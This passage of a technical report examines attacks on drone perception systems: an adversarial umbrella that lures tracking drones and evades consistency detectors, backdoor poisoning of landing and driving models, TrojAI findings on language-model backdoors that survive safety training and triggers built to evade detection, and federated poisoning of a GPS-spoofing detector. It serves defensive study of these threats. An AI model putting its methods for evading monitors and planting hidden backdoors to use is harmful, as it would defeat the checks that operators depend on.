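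These were real flights of unmodified products, so they are stronger evidence than the ground tests, but ten flights give only a rough success rate. Six successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The distances are also approximate, because an observer walked beside the drone and read its position from markers on the ground.

To check that the pattern was responsible, the researchers also tested a plain black umbrella. It had no effect on any of the drones in ten repeated tests, so hiding the person was not enough to draw them closer. The Mini 4 Pro's screen showed its tracking box locking onto a small part of the pattern. In that flight the drone was moving forward at 5 metres a second and descending at 2.5, fast enough to cover the last 6 metres in about a second. The researchers also caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the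 umbrella once it was within reach.

Xie and colleagues suspect the two lighter drones crashed because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's tracking checks. They may be right, but the starting distances could explain much of the difference. For a drone to come within half a metre, the target's apparent size must fall to a quarter if the drone starts at 2 metres, and to a twenty-fourth if it starts at 12. A simple pattern could plausibly cause the first reduction but not the second. Testing the Mini 4 Pro at a following distance of 2 metres would have given a better comparison.

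### Would anyone notice the umbrella?

The researchers surveyed 200 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Participants watched a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a day without rain. Of these participants, 116 did not notice the umbrella, 65 noticed it but paid little attention, and 19 paid special attention. When asked directly, 158 said using an umbrella in dry weather was not abnormal.

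Participants then compared the FlyTrap umbrella with eight ordinary ones from shops. About 13% chose it as the most eye-catching, which put it in joint third place. Ten people chose it as the most suspicious, fewer than the 22 or so expected if everyone had picked at random. Three thought it could be used illegally.

This is good evidence that the printed pattern attracts little suspicion. The survey did not ask about crouching behind the umbrella and pointing it at the drone, which makes the attack work better but might attract more suspicion. The most important observer may also be the drone's operator, who can see on the screen that the box has shrunk and take back control if there is time.

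### Checking the tracker for consistency

Several research groups have built detectors that check a vision system's output for contradictions. A spatial check examines one frame, for example to see whether a box labelled as a person has a person's proportions. A temporal check compares successive frames to see whether the box moves and changes size as a person's would. Xie and colleagues tested three such detectors, all designed for other vision tasks, such as those in self-driving cars.

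PercepGuard uses only the boxes. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence in order, takes the last ten boxes and predicts what kind of object would move and change shape that way. If the prediction is anything other than a pedestrian, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

VOGUES adds two checks. An object detector searches the same frame for people. VOGUES then measures how well the detector's box matches the tracker's by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. For the second check, a pose estimator finds the person's limbs, and a recurrent network scores whether they move like human limbs. If either score is below 0.5, VOGUES raises an alarm.

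VisionGuard monitors the drone's own motion. It predicts its velocity from recent values and raises an alarm when prediction errors build up, on the assumption that a deceived vision system will make the drone move jerkily.

The researchers first ran the ordinary attack against PercepGuard and VOGUES, and both detected it fairly well. They then tried an adaptive attack, designing the pattern so that the false box kept human proportions and shrank gradually, as if the person were walking away at a believable speed. Against VOGUES, the pattern also had to make the object detector and the pose estimator detect the posture the person had just before opening the umbrella. The table shows alarm rates averaged across the four trackers.

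| Detector | No umbrella | Ordinary umbrella | FlyTrap | FlyTrap, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

The adapted attack almost completely defeats PercepGuard. PercepGuard's alarm rate of 2.8% is four times the false-alarm rate in these videos, but the difference comes from two of the four trackers. For MixFormer and the ResNet version of SiamRPN, the adapted attack set off no more alarms than normal tracking did, so even a detector that combined this evidence over many frames could not detect the attack on those two trackers.

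The result for VOGUES is less clear. Xie and colleagues argue that a usable detector has to tolerate ordinary umbrellas, and the adapted attack sets off fewer alarms than those do. That is reasonable for a drone that has to work in the rain. In dry weather, few people on open ground put up an umbrella, and an operator might want a warning when one appears. VOGUES raised the alarm in about half the cases even against the adapted attack, compared with 3.7% with no umbrella, so it could still work as a detector of suspicious umbrellas. The researchers also had to modify VOGUES to follow a single target and retrain its pose network, because its developers had not released theirs, so the original version might perform differently.

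VisionGuard did worst, missing the attack in a flight simulator at every threshold the researchers tried, even some that caused a false alarm during normal tracking. They tested only one attack sequence and one normal sequence, each about 13 seconds long, so they could not calculate a detection rate. But the explanation for the failure is convincing. A tracker searches near the last box and is biased toward small changes, so the drone approaches the umbrella as smoothly as it would approach a person who was really walking away.

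These checks are weak mainly because they depend on data the attacker can influence. PercepGuard relies on boxes that the attacker influences, and the extra networks in VOGUES process the same image, in which the attacker controls a large printed area. Adding more networks makes the pattern harder to design, but adapting the pattern lowered its score only modestly, if at all, in these tests. The pattern adapted to PercepGuard scored between 1.9 percentage points lower and 15.5 points higher than the unadapted one, depending on the tracker. Adapting it to VOGUES lowered the score by about 9 or 10 points on three trackers and raised it by 6 on the fourth.

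The adapted attack also needs the most knowledge, because its designer must know which tracker and which detector the drone uses. The researchers tested it on recorded video and in simulation but not on the commercial drones, so they have not shown that a single printed umbrella can pull a flying drone to within half a metre while passing these checks.

### Range, angle and light

The person has to see the drone to point an umbrella at it. Xie and colleagues designed the attack for distances up to 20 metres, about as far as most consumer drones will follow a person. When they filmed the printed umbrellas with a phone, some still shrank the box at 30 to 40 metres. Police drones can work from much farther away. One Skydio model's zoom camera can read a number plate from about 250 metres, and a person at that distance would probably not know the drone was there.

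In simulation, the pattern worked about equally well when the umbrella was pointed up to 10 degrees away from the drone, and lost much of its effect only at around 30 degrees. A second drone watching from another side would therefore see little of the pattern, although the umbrella might block its view of the person.

The effect of weather and light is less certain. Bell writes that the attack can work in a variety of weather and lighting conditions, and the researchers varied brightness and contrast when designing the patterns. But they do not report flight results separately for different weather or light, so it is hard to tell how well the umbrella would work when wet or with the sun behind it.

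### Measuring the distance a second way

With a depth sensor, the drone would not have to rely on the size of the box to judge distance. The sensor would also expose the attack, because the drone could calculate the person's height from *s* = *p·d*/*f*. If the sensor measures 5 metres but the box is still as tall as it was at 10 metres, a person who was 1.7 metres tall now appears to be 0.85 metres tall. The calculated height also drops when someone sits down, so the drone should not treat every drop as an attack, but it could safely stop approaching whatever the cause. DroneXL (2026) suggests that drones should check the camera's result against depth sensors, satellite positioning or motion sensors before acting on it, but acknowledges that this is difficult on light consumer hardware. The site says that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle-avoidance sensors.

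A drone without a depth sensor could roughly estimate its distance from the person using its altitude and viewing angle. FlyTrap falsifies the size of the box but leaves it on the umbrella, so the direction to the person stays roughly correct. A drone 5 metres above the person and looking down at 30 degrees must be 10 metres away. If the angle steepens to 60 degrees at the same height, the distance has fallen to about 5.8 metres, whatever the size of the box. This check would be easy to add, but it assumes fairly level ground and gives almost no information when the drone flies near head height. The researchers did not test either kind of distance check.

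Xie and colleagues mainly discuss making the tracker more robust. Adversarial training retrains a network on attack patterns, and certified defences prove limits on its output. Both mostly protect image classifiers, and Xie and colleagues knew of no version of either for trackers. Blurring or otherwise altering the picture before it reaches the tracker would be easier, but they expect this to fail against patterns designed to survive such changes. One earlier defence for trackers cleans each frame by repeated calculation, which they consider too slow for a drone that could lose its target in the meantime. Their talk slides list adversarial training and certified defences for trackers as future work, and add that these must run in real time.

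The researchers informed DJI and HoverAir before publishing, but neither the paper nor the university's announcement mentions a reply or a fix. DroneXL asked DJI for comment in February 2026, and its article still included no reply in November. A software update could probably limit how close a drone comes to its target, at least on models with sensors that measure the distance. The HoverAir X1 would need new hardware or a better tracker.

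## Poisoned training images and the control of data provenance

FlyTrap exploits weaknesses that ordinary training left in a tracker by accident. An attacker who can reach the training images can plant a weakness deliberately and choose what triggers it. Suppose a company trains a drone's landing system on 10,000 aerial photographs from five suppliers. One supplier, or someone who has broken into its computers, adds a small mark to 100 photographs of landing pads and mislabels the pads. The trained network identifies unmarked pads correctly but misidentifies any pad that carries the mark.

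The attacker needs access only to some of the training data and, later, to a real pad. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls this a dirty-label attack because the attacker replaces the true labels. Researchers have been testing it on overhead images for several years. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes an early experiment on a public land-use image dataset, in which researchers mixed falsely labelled images containing a trigger with clean ones and trained a standard image classifier on both.

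### A backdoor in a landing-pad classifier

Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, planted a backdoor in a network that recognises landing pads. They filmed various pads from a small uncrewed aircraft, extracted more than 5,000 pictures from the videos and used about 3,000 of them for training. Roughly 900 of the training pictures (30%) contained the trigger, a small chessboard pattern. The researchers gave these pictures wrong labels, for example marking a safe pad as unsafe. They call the network VGG16, a standard image classifier, in the methods section, but DroNet in the abstract.

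The network classified 96.4% of clean pictures correctly and 73.3% of those in the triggered test. If every picture in that test carried the trigger, the backdoor was fairly weak, because the network still classified most of them correctly. But if only 30% carried it, as in training, the trigger worked on about 81% of the triggered pictures. The paper gives no separate attack success rate to show which reading is right. It also gives no result for a network trained only on clean pictures, so it is unclear whether the poisoning reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

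Poisoning 30% of the photographs would be hard for an attacker. If five suppliers provide equal shares, one supplier could poison at most 20% of the total. The researchers also added the pattern digitally and did not test it in flight. A pattern painted on a real pad would have to work with a moving camera, in changing light and at different heights.

### Why an acceptance test misses it

The company in the example has a much smaller share of poisoned images, 1%, and its acceptance test will probably not reveal them. Let *a* be the network's accuracy on clean pictures, *s* the share of triggered pictures on which the backdoor works, and *π* the share of test pictures that contain the trigger. The measured accuracy is roughly

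(1 − *π*)·*a* + *π*·(1 − *s*).

If no test picture contains the trigger, *π* is zero and *s* does not affect the score. The network scores *a*, say 96%, whether the backdoor works every time or does not exist. The poisoning also need not lower *a*, because the network can easily use the mark to learn the 100 unusual labels as an exception, without changing how it treats unmarked pads.

Testing on pictures held back from the suppliers' own deliveries can lead the company to choose a backdoored network over a clean one. Of 2,000 such pictures, about 20 would contain the mark, and their labels would be false too. A backdoored network's answers on those pictures match the false labels, and it scores about 96%. A clean network gives the true answers, which count as mistakes, and scores about 95%.

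If the company's own staff label the test pictures, the two scores swap. But with 2,000 pictures, chance alone can shift the result by about 0.9 percentage points either way, so a one-point drop would not stand out. Examining each error would help more, because the tester would find about 80 ordinary mistakes and 20 that all involve the same mark.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that appears nowhere in the test data. If one photograph in 100,000 contains something similar, the company would need to test about 300,000 photographs for a 95% chance of including at least one. A single error caused by the trigger would then be hard to notice among about 12,000 ordinary errors.

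### How many poisoned images are enough

An attacker who poisons 1% of the training images might well succeed, judging by *CIS-BA* (2025). It describes a backdoor in YOLOv3, a common object detector, that is triggered by a real scene of a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success rate rose with the share of poisoned samples and levelled off above 0.9%, while the detector's performance on ordinary scenes stayed stable. These figures come from a single non-aerial test video, so 0.9% is a rough guide at best.

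Other detectors are harder to poison. In traffic-sign tests reported in *BadDet+* (2026), BadDet, an older attack designed to make detectors mislabel objects, worked on only two of the designs tested, and only when the attacker poisoned more than half the data. With another attack, poisoning more of the data made little difference. The paper also notes that researchers calculate the poisoning rate in different ways, so a threshold from one experiment may not apply to another.

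The smallest shares of poisoned data come from attacks on language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In one study, poisoning 0.1% of a model's initial training text was enough for three of four attacks to survive later safety training. For an attack that only made the model useless, 0.001% was enough. A different attack, on the human ratings used to train such models, needed about 5%. Language models learn from so much text that 0.1% can be an enormous number of documents, whereas 1% of the landing photographs is 100 files.

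### A car that loses sight of a cyclist

A backdoor in a self-driving car can corrupt the system's predictions of the next few moments. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a car's front camera from recent ones. Another network uses this prediction to choose the car's path.

The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet. In each poisoned sequence, the researchers inserted the rider into four past frames but left the four following frames unaltered, with no rider. The world model learned to predict that this rider would disappear. The researchers did not alter the data for the path-choosing network, but the world model's error still passed to it, so it treated the road as clear. The table gives results for cases where the rider appeared in all four past frames.

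| Share of poisoned sequences | Rider vanishes from the prediction | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one in ordinary driving. At 5% poisoning, the error score for the predicted video fell from 29.5 to 22.8, and the error in the planned path fell from 37.2 to 33.8. These differences may be due to chance, but a buyer comparing the models on ordinary footage would have preferred the poisoned one.

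The backdoor was easier to detect when the researchers tried objects similar to the trigger. A rider in blue caused the full failure in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, compared with 12.5% for the clean model with the yellow rider. A tester who did not know the trigger but tried many kinds of cyclist might therefore notice that something was wrong. Varying the markings, vehicles and people around a pad seems a promising way to test a landing system too.

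Shuai and colleagues tested one trigger on one system, using recorded road footage. They counted a path as unsafe if it continued forwards when the car should have given way. They did not measure collisions or test a defence. The results are good evidence that poisoned predictions can cause a planner to produce unsafe paths even when the planner itself has not been tampered with, but they come from cars, and an aircraft sees different scenes and moves in three dimensions.

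### Tracing each photograph to its source

Since testing is unreliable, the company also has to control who can change its data. Data provenance is a verifiable record of where the data came from, who handled it and whether it has changed. In May 2025, CISA, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies issued guidance on AI data security that covers hashing, signing and lineage.

The camera calculates a hash of each photograph immediately after taking it. A hash is a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, that changes unpredictably if even one pixel changes. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The camera then signs the hash, the time and the position with a private key stored in a protected chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but creating one requires the private key. If the supplier signs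 the photographs only when it ships them, somebody could have altered them before they were signed.

One signature can cover a whole delivery. The supplier combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until a single value remains, which it signs. To check one photograph out of 10,000, the company needs only about 14 other hashes, so it can detect a substituted file without downloading the full delivery again.

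Labels need their own signatures, because an attacker may change only the labels and not the photographs. Reese and colleagues describe this in semantic backdoors, where the trigger is something already in the photograph, such as a red car. Each labeller should sign the label together with the photograph's hash, so that nobody can alter the label or attach it to a different photograph undetected. A dishonest labeller can still sign a false label, but if the company finds it, it will know whose other work to check.

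Cropping, shrinking or compressing a photograph for training produces a new file with a different hash, which the camera never signed. A lineage record links the new file to the original by listing the original's hash, the operation, the software version, the person responsible and the new hash. An auditor can repeat the operation and compare the result. The record should allow additions but no deletions. If a supplier later proves dishonest, the company can look up every model trained on that supplier's photographs.

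The company could also test the suppliers' photographs directly. It could train a network on the photographs from four suppliers, run it on those from the fifth, and list every case where the network's answer differs from the label. A network trained without the marked photographs would usually give answers that differ from their false labels. If each supplier provides 2,000 photographs and the network's ordinary error rate is 4%, the dishonest supplier's list would contain about 80 ordinary disagreements and most of the 100 poisoned images. One person could review these roughly 180 photographs in an afternoon. Repeating the check for all five suppliers would mean training five networks and reviewing about 500 photographs. The check could miss poisoned images if several suppliers bought from the same source, because the network's training photographs would then contain the same poison.

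The company should also sign the finished model, because an attacker can edit the weights without touching the data. Reese and colleagues cite a method that planted backdoors in language models this way with only 15 clean samples and their poisoned versions. They also warn that an attacker can download a public model, add a backdoor and re-upload it under a similar name. The signature should cover the weights, the network's structure, the training code and the hash of the dataset. The drone checks the signature before loading the model and refuses any file that fails. Comparing the structure with the published design should also expose backdoors built into the structure, which Reese and colleagues consider relatively easy to find.

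Retraining on new data raises all these questions again. The company can quarantine new photographs until they pass the checks, train on an isolated computer using only photographs whose hashes are on a fixed, approved list, and keep the previous model ready in case it has to revert. It should run the old and new models on the same pictures and investigate unexpected changes. Drones that train a shared model on their own flights need even stricter controls, since every drone supplies training data. A red team can test the whole process by slipping harmless marked photographs into a delivery and checking whether anyone notices them.

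### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that a file has not changed since someone signed it, but not whether someone tampered with the scene before it was photographed. Suppose an attacker paints a small symbol beside several landing pads that are unsafe because thin cables cross them, and a supplier then photographs the pads for training data. The photographs are genuine and the labels are correct, but the symbol is easier to see than the cables, so the network may learn that the symbol means danger. The attacker can then paint it beside a safe pad to keep drones from landing there.

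Networks also learn such shortcuts without an attack. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and give the example of a network that always associates cows with grass. An attacker who finds one can exploit it without poisoning any data. Natural trojans make it hard to tell from the model alone whether a suspicious response comes from sabotage or poor training, though a landing system needs a fix in either case.

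A trigger can also be the way nearby objects move. In one TrojAI simulation, a wheeled robot normally drove to a target and avoided an obstacle. The researchers trained it to pursue the obstacle when other objects followed it or moved alongside it in a fixed formation. Each reading from the robot's laser sensor was accurate, and a digital signature on it would have been valid. An AI pilot could in principle be trained to respond to a formation of nearby aircraft in the same way.

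The table compares four ways of planting a backdoor in the landing system.

| What the attacker does | Camera signature still valid? | Best chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits photographs after the camera takes them | No | Checking the signature |
| Changes labels only | Yes | Signed labels and a second labeller |
| Stages a real scene with correct labels | Yes | More varied photographs and tests with unusual markings |
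| Edits the finished weights | Yes | Checking the model's signature |

The rider in BadDreamer belongs in the top row because somebody had to insert him into the video after filming. A developer who accepted only footage signed by the camera would have rejected those sequences. Many public datasets lack these signatures, so this rule would also exclude a lot of useful data.

### Searching the training data

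When provenance is incomplete, the company can search the photographs for signs of poisoning. A common method is to look for outliers in the network's internal features, the numbers that a late layer produces for each photograph. The 100 marked photographs show safe pads with a false "unsafe" label, so their features will probably differ from those of pads that really are unsafe.

For each label, the company calculates the average features *μ* and finds the direction *v* in which the features vary most. It then gives each photograph *x*, with features *φ*(*x*), the score

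((*φ*(*x*) − *μ*)·*v*)².

Photographs with high scores are far from the rest along this direction. If 1,000 photographs have the label "unsafe", 100 of them are poisoned, and the company removes the 150 with the highest scores, it might remove all 100 poisoned ones along with 50 good ones. The good ones could include rare but valuable pictures, such as pads in snow, so somebody should check all 150 before deleting them.

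The method requires the full training data and works best when the poisoned photographs are few and clearly different from the rest. It would probably have difficulty detecting the painted symbol, because those pads really are unsafe and belong with the others. Reese and colleagues also cite a study in which simple anomaly detection failed to stop the poisoning of human preference data for language models. That result does not carry over directly to images, but it is a reason not to rely on outliers alone.

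Another method, STRIP, checks pictures while the system is in use. It overlays each incoming picture with many others and runs the network on each combination. An ordinary picture gives varied answers because the overlays hide some of its features. If a trigger dominates the network's decision, the answer stays almost the same. STRIP measures this variety as entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the network's probability for answer *i*. Low entropy suggests a trigger. The extra runs take time that a landing drone may not have, and STRIP will miss a trigger that the overlays easily disrupt.

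### Reconstructing the trigger

A company that buys a finished model usually has no access to its training data. TrojAI focused on this situation, and its teams developed two main approaches: reconstructing the trigger and analysing the weights.

Trigger reconstruction, which the TrojAI teams call trigger inversion, relies on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. To make a clean network mistake a safe pad for an unsafe one, someone usually has to change a large part of the picture. In a backdoored network, a small mark is enough. The defender looks for the smallest change that produces each possible answer *t* by choosing a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which determines where the pattern covers the picture, to minimise

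Σ *L*(*f*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m·p*), *t*) + *λ*|*m*|.

Here *f* is the network, the sum runs over a few clean pictures *x*, and *L* is large when the network's answer is not *t*. The term *λ*|*m*| penalises large masks. If most answers need a mask covering a fifth of the picture but one needs only a hundredth, the defender has probably found a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an early defence that Reese and colleagues describe, compares reconstructed triggers across the possible answers this way.

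The search for a trigger is much larger in object detectors, because an image contains many possible boxes and any of them could change to any label. Existing methods took about 50 hours per model on average, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, shortens the search by selecting the most suspicious pairs of labels first. It starts with all the boxes, drops those that respond least, and considers only polygon-shaped triggers. These steps usually cut the time to a few hundred seconds.

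ODSCAN then has to separate real backdoors from natural weaknesses, whose success rates can overlap. Some patches change a clean detector's output in more than half of cases, while an imperfectly reconstructed trigger may work only 50–70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the detector's confidence in the changed boxes. Ex-Ray, a tool from the same team, addresses false alarms in image classifiers. It compares the features involved in a suspected trigger with the normal differences between the two classes, and dismisses the trigger if they largely match. This raised the accuracy of one earlier scanner by 17–41%.

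### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for backdoors in a network's weights, without running the network on any pictures. The defender collects many networks, some with backdoors and some without, and calculates statistics for each layer's weights, such as the mean, the largest weight and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A conventional classifier then learns which statistics indicate a backdoor.

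The method is fast, and the defender does not need to know what the trigger looks like. But suitable examples are required, and the trace is fainter in large networks. They have more spare capacity, so a backdoor can be spread over many tiny weight changes instead of changing some weights noticeably, as it does in a small network. Detection is easier if the supplier started from a known public model, because the defender can subtract the original weights and examine only the difference.

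### What TrojAI measured

TrojAI tested both approaches on hundreds of models in a series of rounds. Round 13 is the most relevant to aircraft. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* describes object detectors trained either on aerial photographs or on artificial traffic signs placed over road scenes. The triggers could make a detector miss an object, mislabel it, misplace its box or detect an object that wasn't there. Some worked only in a particular colour, texture or position. Competitors received 128 models to learn from. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* states that half of these had backdoors. NIST then scored the competitors' backdoor detectors on 192 unseen models.

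In round 13, ODSCAN came first with an AUC of 0.926, while one team's weight analysis scored 0.75. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The weight analysis was also slow, taking about 34 hours for all the models because it had to calculate so many statistics. It had scored 0.95 or more in rounds with smaller networks, including two on reinforcement learning, the method used to train many AI pilots.

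Over two rounds with 594 models, about half of them backdoored, ODSCAN was right 94% of the time. These are good results for a hard task, but they combine aerial and road images and do not include a false-alarm rate. If ODSCAN detected 94% of backdoors and raised false alarms on 6% of clean models, and one in every 1,000 models a company bought had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 65 would be real. The company could still use ODSCAN to decide which models to examine closely, but rejecting every flagged model would discard many good ones.

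The detectors performed worse on unfamiliar models. NIST and its partners took detectors from three early rounds on image classification and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's round 2 detectors did well on that round, generalised a little to round 3 and did poorly on round 4. The same team's later detectors generalised better, which suggests that exposure to more types of attack helps. Reese and colleagues also report that methods that work for images often fail for language and need substantial changes.

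In a test on networks that detect malicious Android apps, one backdoor detector scored an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the hardest way of choosing the trigger. An average can therefore hide a type of attack that the detector barely notices. These were small networks that did not process images, so the size of the drop may be different for networks that process aerial images.

An attacker who expects trigger reconstruction can also design the backdoor to evade it. Reconstruction searches for the trigger by improving a candidate pattern in small steps, each guided by how the network's output changes. One TrojAI team developed GRASP, a way of poisoning a network so that this guidance no longer leads to the trigger. GRASP defeated reconstruction without weakening the backdoor or making it easier for other defences to remove. A clean result from one detector is therefore limited evidence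 that a network has no backdoor, especially if the supplier could have known which detector the company would use.

### Repairing a backdoored model

When a detector finds a backdoor, the safest response is to discard the model and train a new one on trusted data. This may be too expensive, or the company may not have the data, so TrojAI also tested repairs. It scored them by fidelity, which is the proportion of the attack's success that the repair removes multiplied by the proportion of ordinary accuracy that remains. If a repair reduces a trigger's success rate from 90% to 9% and ordinary accuracy from 96% to 92%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.96, or about 0.86.

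On image classifiers, removing suspicious weights achieved a fidelity of only 0.52. A method from SRI International used a second network to recognise triggered pictures and correct the first network's internal signals. This achieved a fidelity of 0.97 and reduced the trigger's success rate to 7%. The second network was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and it used 300 clean reference pictures. In a related test, replacing the reference pictures with pictures of a different kind raised the trigger's success rate from about 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy on pictures without the trigger from 97% to 90%. A company with an unusual landing camera might have no suitable models or pictures for this method.

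Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still unsolved. Some backdoors survive when the model is retrained for a new task, including BadNets, the first one published for image classifiers. Training language models to resist attacks has sometimes taught them to recognise their backdoor triggers more precisely.

### No public case in a fielded aircraft

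There appears to be no publicly documented case of a poisoned model in a fielded aircraft. The landing-pad classifier and TrojAI's aerial detectors were research models, and none of the real poisoning incidents mentioned earlier involved an aircraft.

This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. A model with a backdoor appears to work normally until someone triggers it, and an air force that found one would have reason to keep it secret. After a failed landing, an investigator might also blame glare or a dirty lens for a misread pad. With the exact model and a record of where its training photographs came from, the investigator could at least check whether the network had learned to respond to something on the pad.

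## A spoofing detector poisoned by the drones that train it

A neural network that recognises false satellite signals learns from data, so an attacker can poison it. The risk is greater when drones train the network together, because anyone who controls one drone can influence the detector they all use. Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues simulate this attack and test a defence in *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*, an October 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

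### How well the detectors do without poisoning

Most learned spoofing detectors use measurements that a satellite receiver already makes, such as each signal's strength relative to the noise, its Doppler shift and the measured distance to the satellite. Real satellites move in different directions, so these values differ between them. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Self-supervised federated GNSS spoofing detection with opportunistic data*, note that forged signals often have artificially similar values and more power than real ones. Other detectors compare the vehicle's movement as measured by GPS and by other sensors.

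Published accuracy for GPS spoofing detectors is usually high. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on SVM-Based GPS Spoofing Detection Systems* lists earlier detectors that reached 94–96% on simulated attacks, over 95% in a drone study and over 99% on a labelled dataset. These results come from standard test conditions, and a detector can do much worse in a new place.

In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) measured this with recordings from a road vehicle. They trained five neural networks on one set of drives and tested them, without adjustment, at another location where trees partly blocked the sky. The networks still missed fewer than 0.2% of spoofed samples, but the false-alarm rate rose from about 1% to between 9% and 13%, which would make a drone almost unusable.

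The scores for spoofed and normal samples hardly overlapped at the new location, so moving the alarm threshold would probably have removed most of the false alarms. However, the two kinds of sample came from separate recording sessions, so the networks may have been partly telling apart the sessions rather than the signals. That would make the detection look better than it is.

Detectors can also be less accurate on receivers they were not trained on. Liu and Papadimitratos used six phones to record real spoofing at the 2024 Jammertest in Norway, and a detector trained on one phone model performed poorly on the others. New types of attack are a third problem. Researchers often test detectors on TEXBAT, which *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (2017) describes as a public set of recorded spoofing attacks on civil GPS. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting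 for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) reports that, in cross-tests on these recordings, models trained on simple attacks did not generalize to complex ones.

The preprint uses a public dataset from *A DATASET for GPS Spoofing Detection on Unmanned Aerial System* (Aissou, 2022). Aissou recorded genuine signals with a receiver on a road vehicle, to imitate a drone flying, and on rooftops, to imitate one hovering, and then simulated three types of spoofing. *Exploring Multi-Channel GPS Receivers for Detecting Spoofing Attacks on UAVs* (Mouzai, Riahla and colleagues, 2025) appears to use the same data but describes the receiver as mounted on a real drone. The *UAV Attack Dataset* has logs from live spoofing, which its makers recommend over the simulated attacks it also contains.

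The preprint's detector is poor even without an attacker. It classified 71.1% of samples correctly, but about 60% of the data was genuine, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 60%. It detected 52.9% of spoofed samples, and these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Earlier researchers reported over 95% accuracy, apparently on the same data. Jedrzejczak and colleagues first removed duplicate rows and three columns of identifiers, which may explain part of the gap, since a detector can easily recognise test samples it has already seen in training.

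### How two drones can influence ten

In federated learning, drones train a shared detector without sharing their raw data, which could reveal where they have flown. A coordinator sends every drone the current network. Each drone trains it on its own data and returns the changed weights. The simplest way to combine them is federated averaging. If *w* stands for the current weights and Δᵢ for the change made by drone *i*, then with *N* equal members the new weights are

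*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₙ*)/*N*.

The coordinator sends out the new network and the cycle starts again. When ten drones contribute equally, each drone's update carries a tenth of the weight, so the other nine updates greatly dilute a backdoor that one drone adds.

The attacker in the preprint controls two of the ten drones, including their data and updates, but cannot see the honest drones' updates or reach the coordinator. In some of the two drones' spoofed samples, the attacker replaces one measurement with a value typical of genuine signals and labels the sample genuine. The network learns to accept spoofed signals in which that measurement looks normal. To overcome the dilution, the attacker enlarges the two updates so that they produce a larger change with the same share of the weight.

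The attacker also lies about accuracy. Some published schemes give more weight to drones that report more accurate models, and the coordinator cannot check the reports because it doesn't have the drones' data. The lie increases the attacker's weight more when the honest drones report lower accuracy. If eight honest drones report 71% and two attackers claim 100%, each attacker's weight rises from 10% to about 13%. If the honest drones report 95%, it rises only to about 10.4%.

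### Backdoor success and lift

The backdoor success rate is the share of spoofed test samples containing the trigger that the detector accepts as genuine. The attack raised this rate to 87.8% under plain averaging and to 94.0% under averaging weighted by reported accuracy. But even a detector trained without the attack accepted 63.7% of these samples, because the trigger replaces a suspicious measurement with a normal one, which removes some of the evidence of spoofing.

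The lift is the attacked detector's rate minus the honest detector's rate. It was 24.2 percentage points under plain averaging and 30.4 with reported accuracy. This is the fairer measure because it excludes mistakes that the detector would have made without the attack. It can also make a defence look better than it is, since a detector with zero lift here still accepts almost two-thirds of the triggered samples. Jedrzejczak and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a test with truthful reports to isolate the effect of the lie.

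Under plain averaging, the attack lowered overall accuracy from 71.1% to 69.3%, so an operator who monitored only that figure might miss the attack. The detection rate for ordinary spoofing fell much further, from 52.9% to 36.4%. The false-alarm rate, calculated as before, fell from about 17% to 9%. Besides planting a trigger, the attack therefore seems to have made the detector less likely to raise any alarm. An operator who regularly tested the detector on known spoofed signals would have a good chance of noticing.

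### Probing each drone's network

The proposed defence tests every submitted network on samples that the coordinator builds from a small set of its own trusted data. The coordinator takes a spoofed sample, replaces one measurement with a value typical of genuine signals, and keeps the label "spoofed". It repeats this for each of the eight measurements that help distinguish spoofed signals from genuine ones, so it doesn't need to know which measurement the attacker chose.

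Let *d*ᵢ be the share of altered samples that drone *i*'s network detects for one measurement, and *m* the median of this share across all the drones. The median absolute deviation, MAD, is the typical distance between a drone's share and that median. The drone's suspicion score *s*ᵢ is the largest value of

(*m* − *d*ᵢ) / MAD

over the eight measurements, or zero if the drone is never below the median. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The coordinator then gives the drone a trust weight proportional to

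*a*ᵢ · exp(−max(0, *s*ᵢ − 2)),

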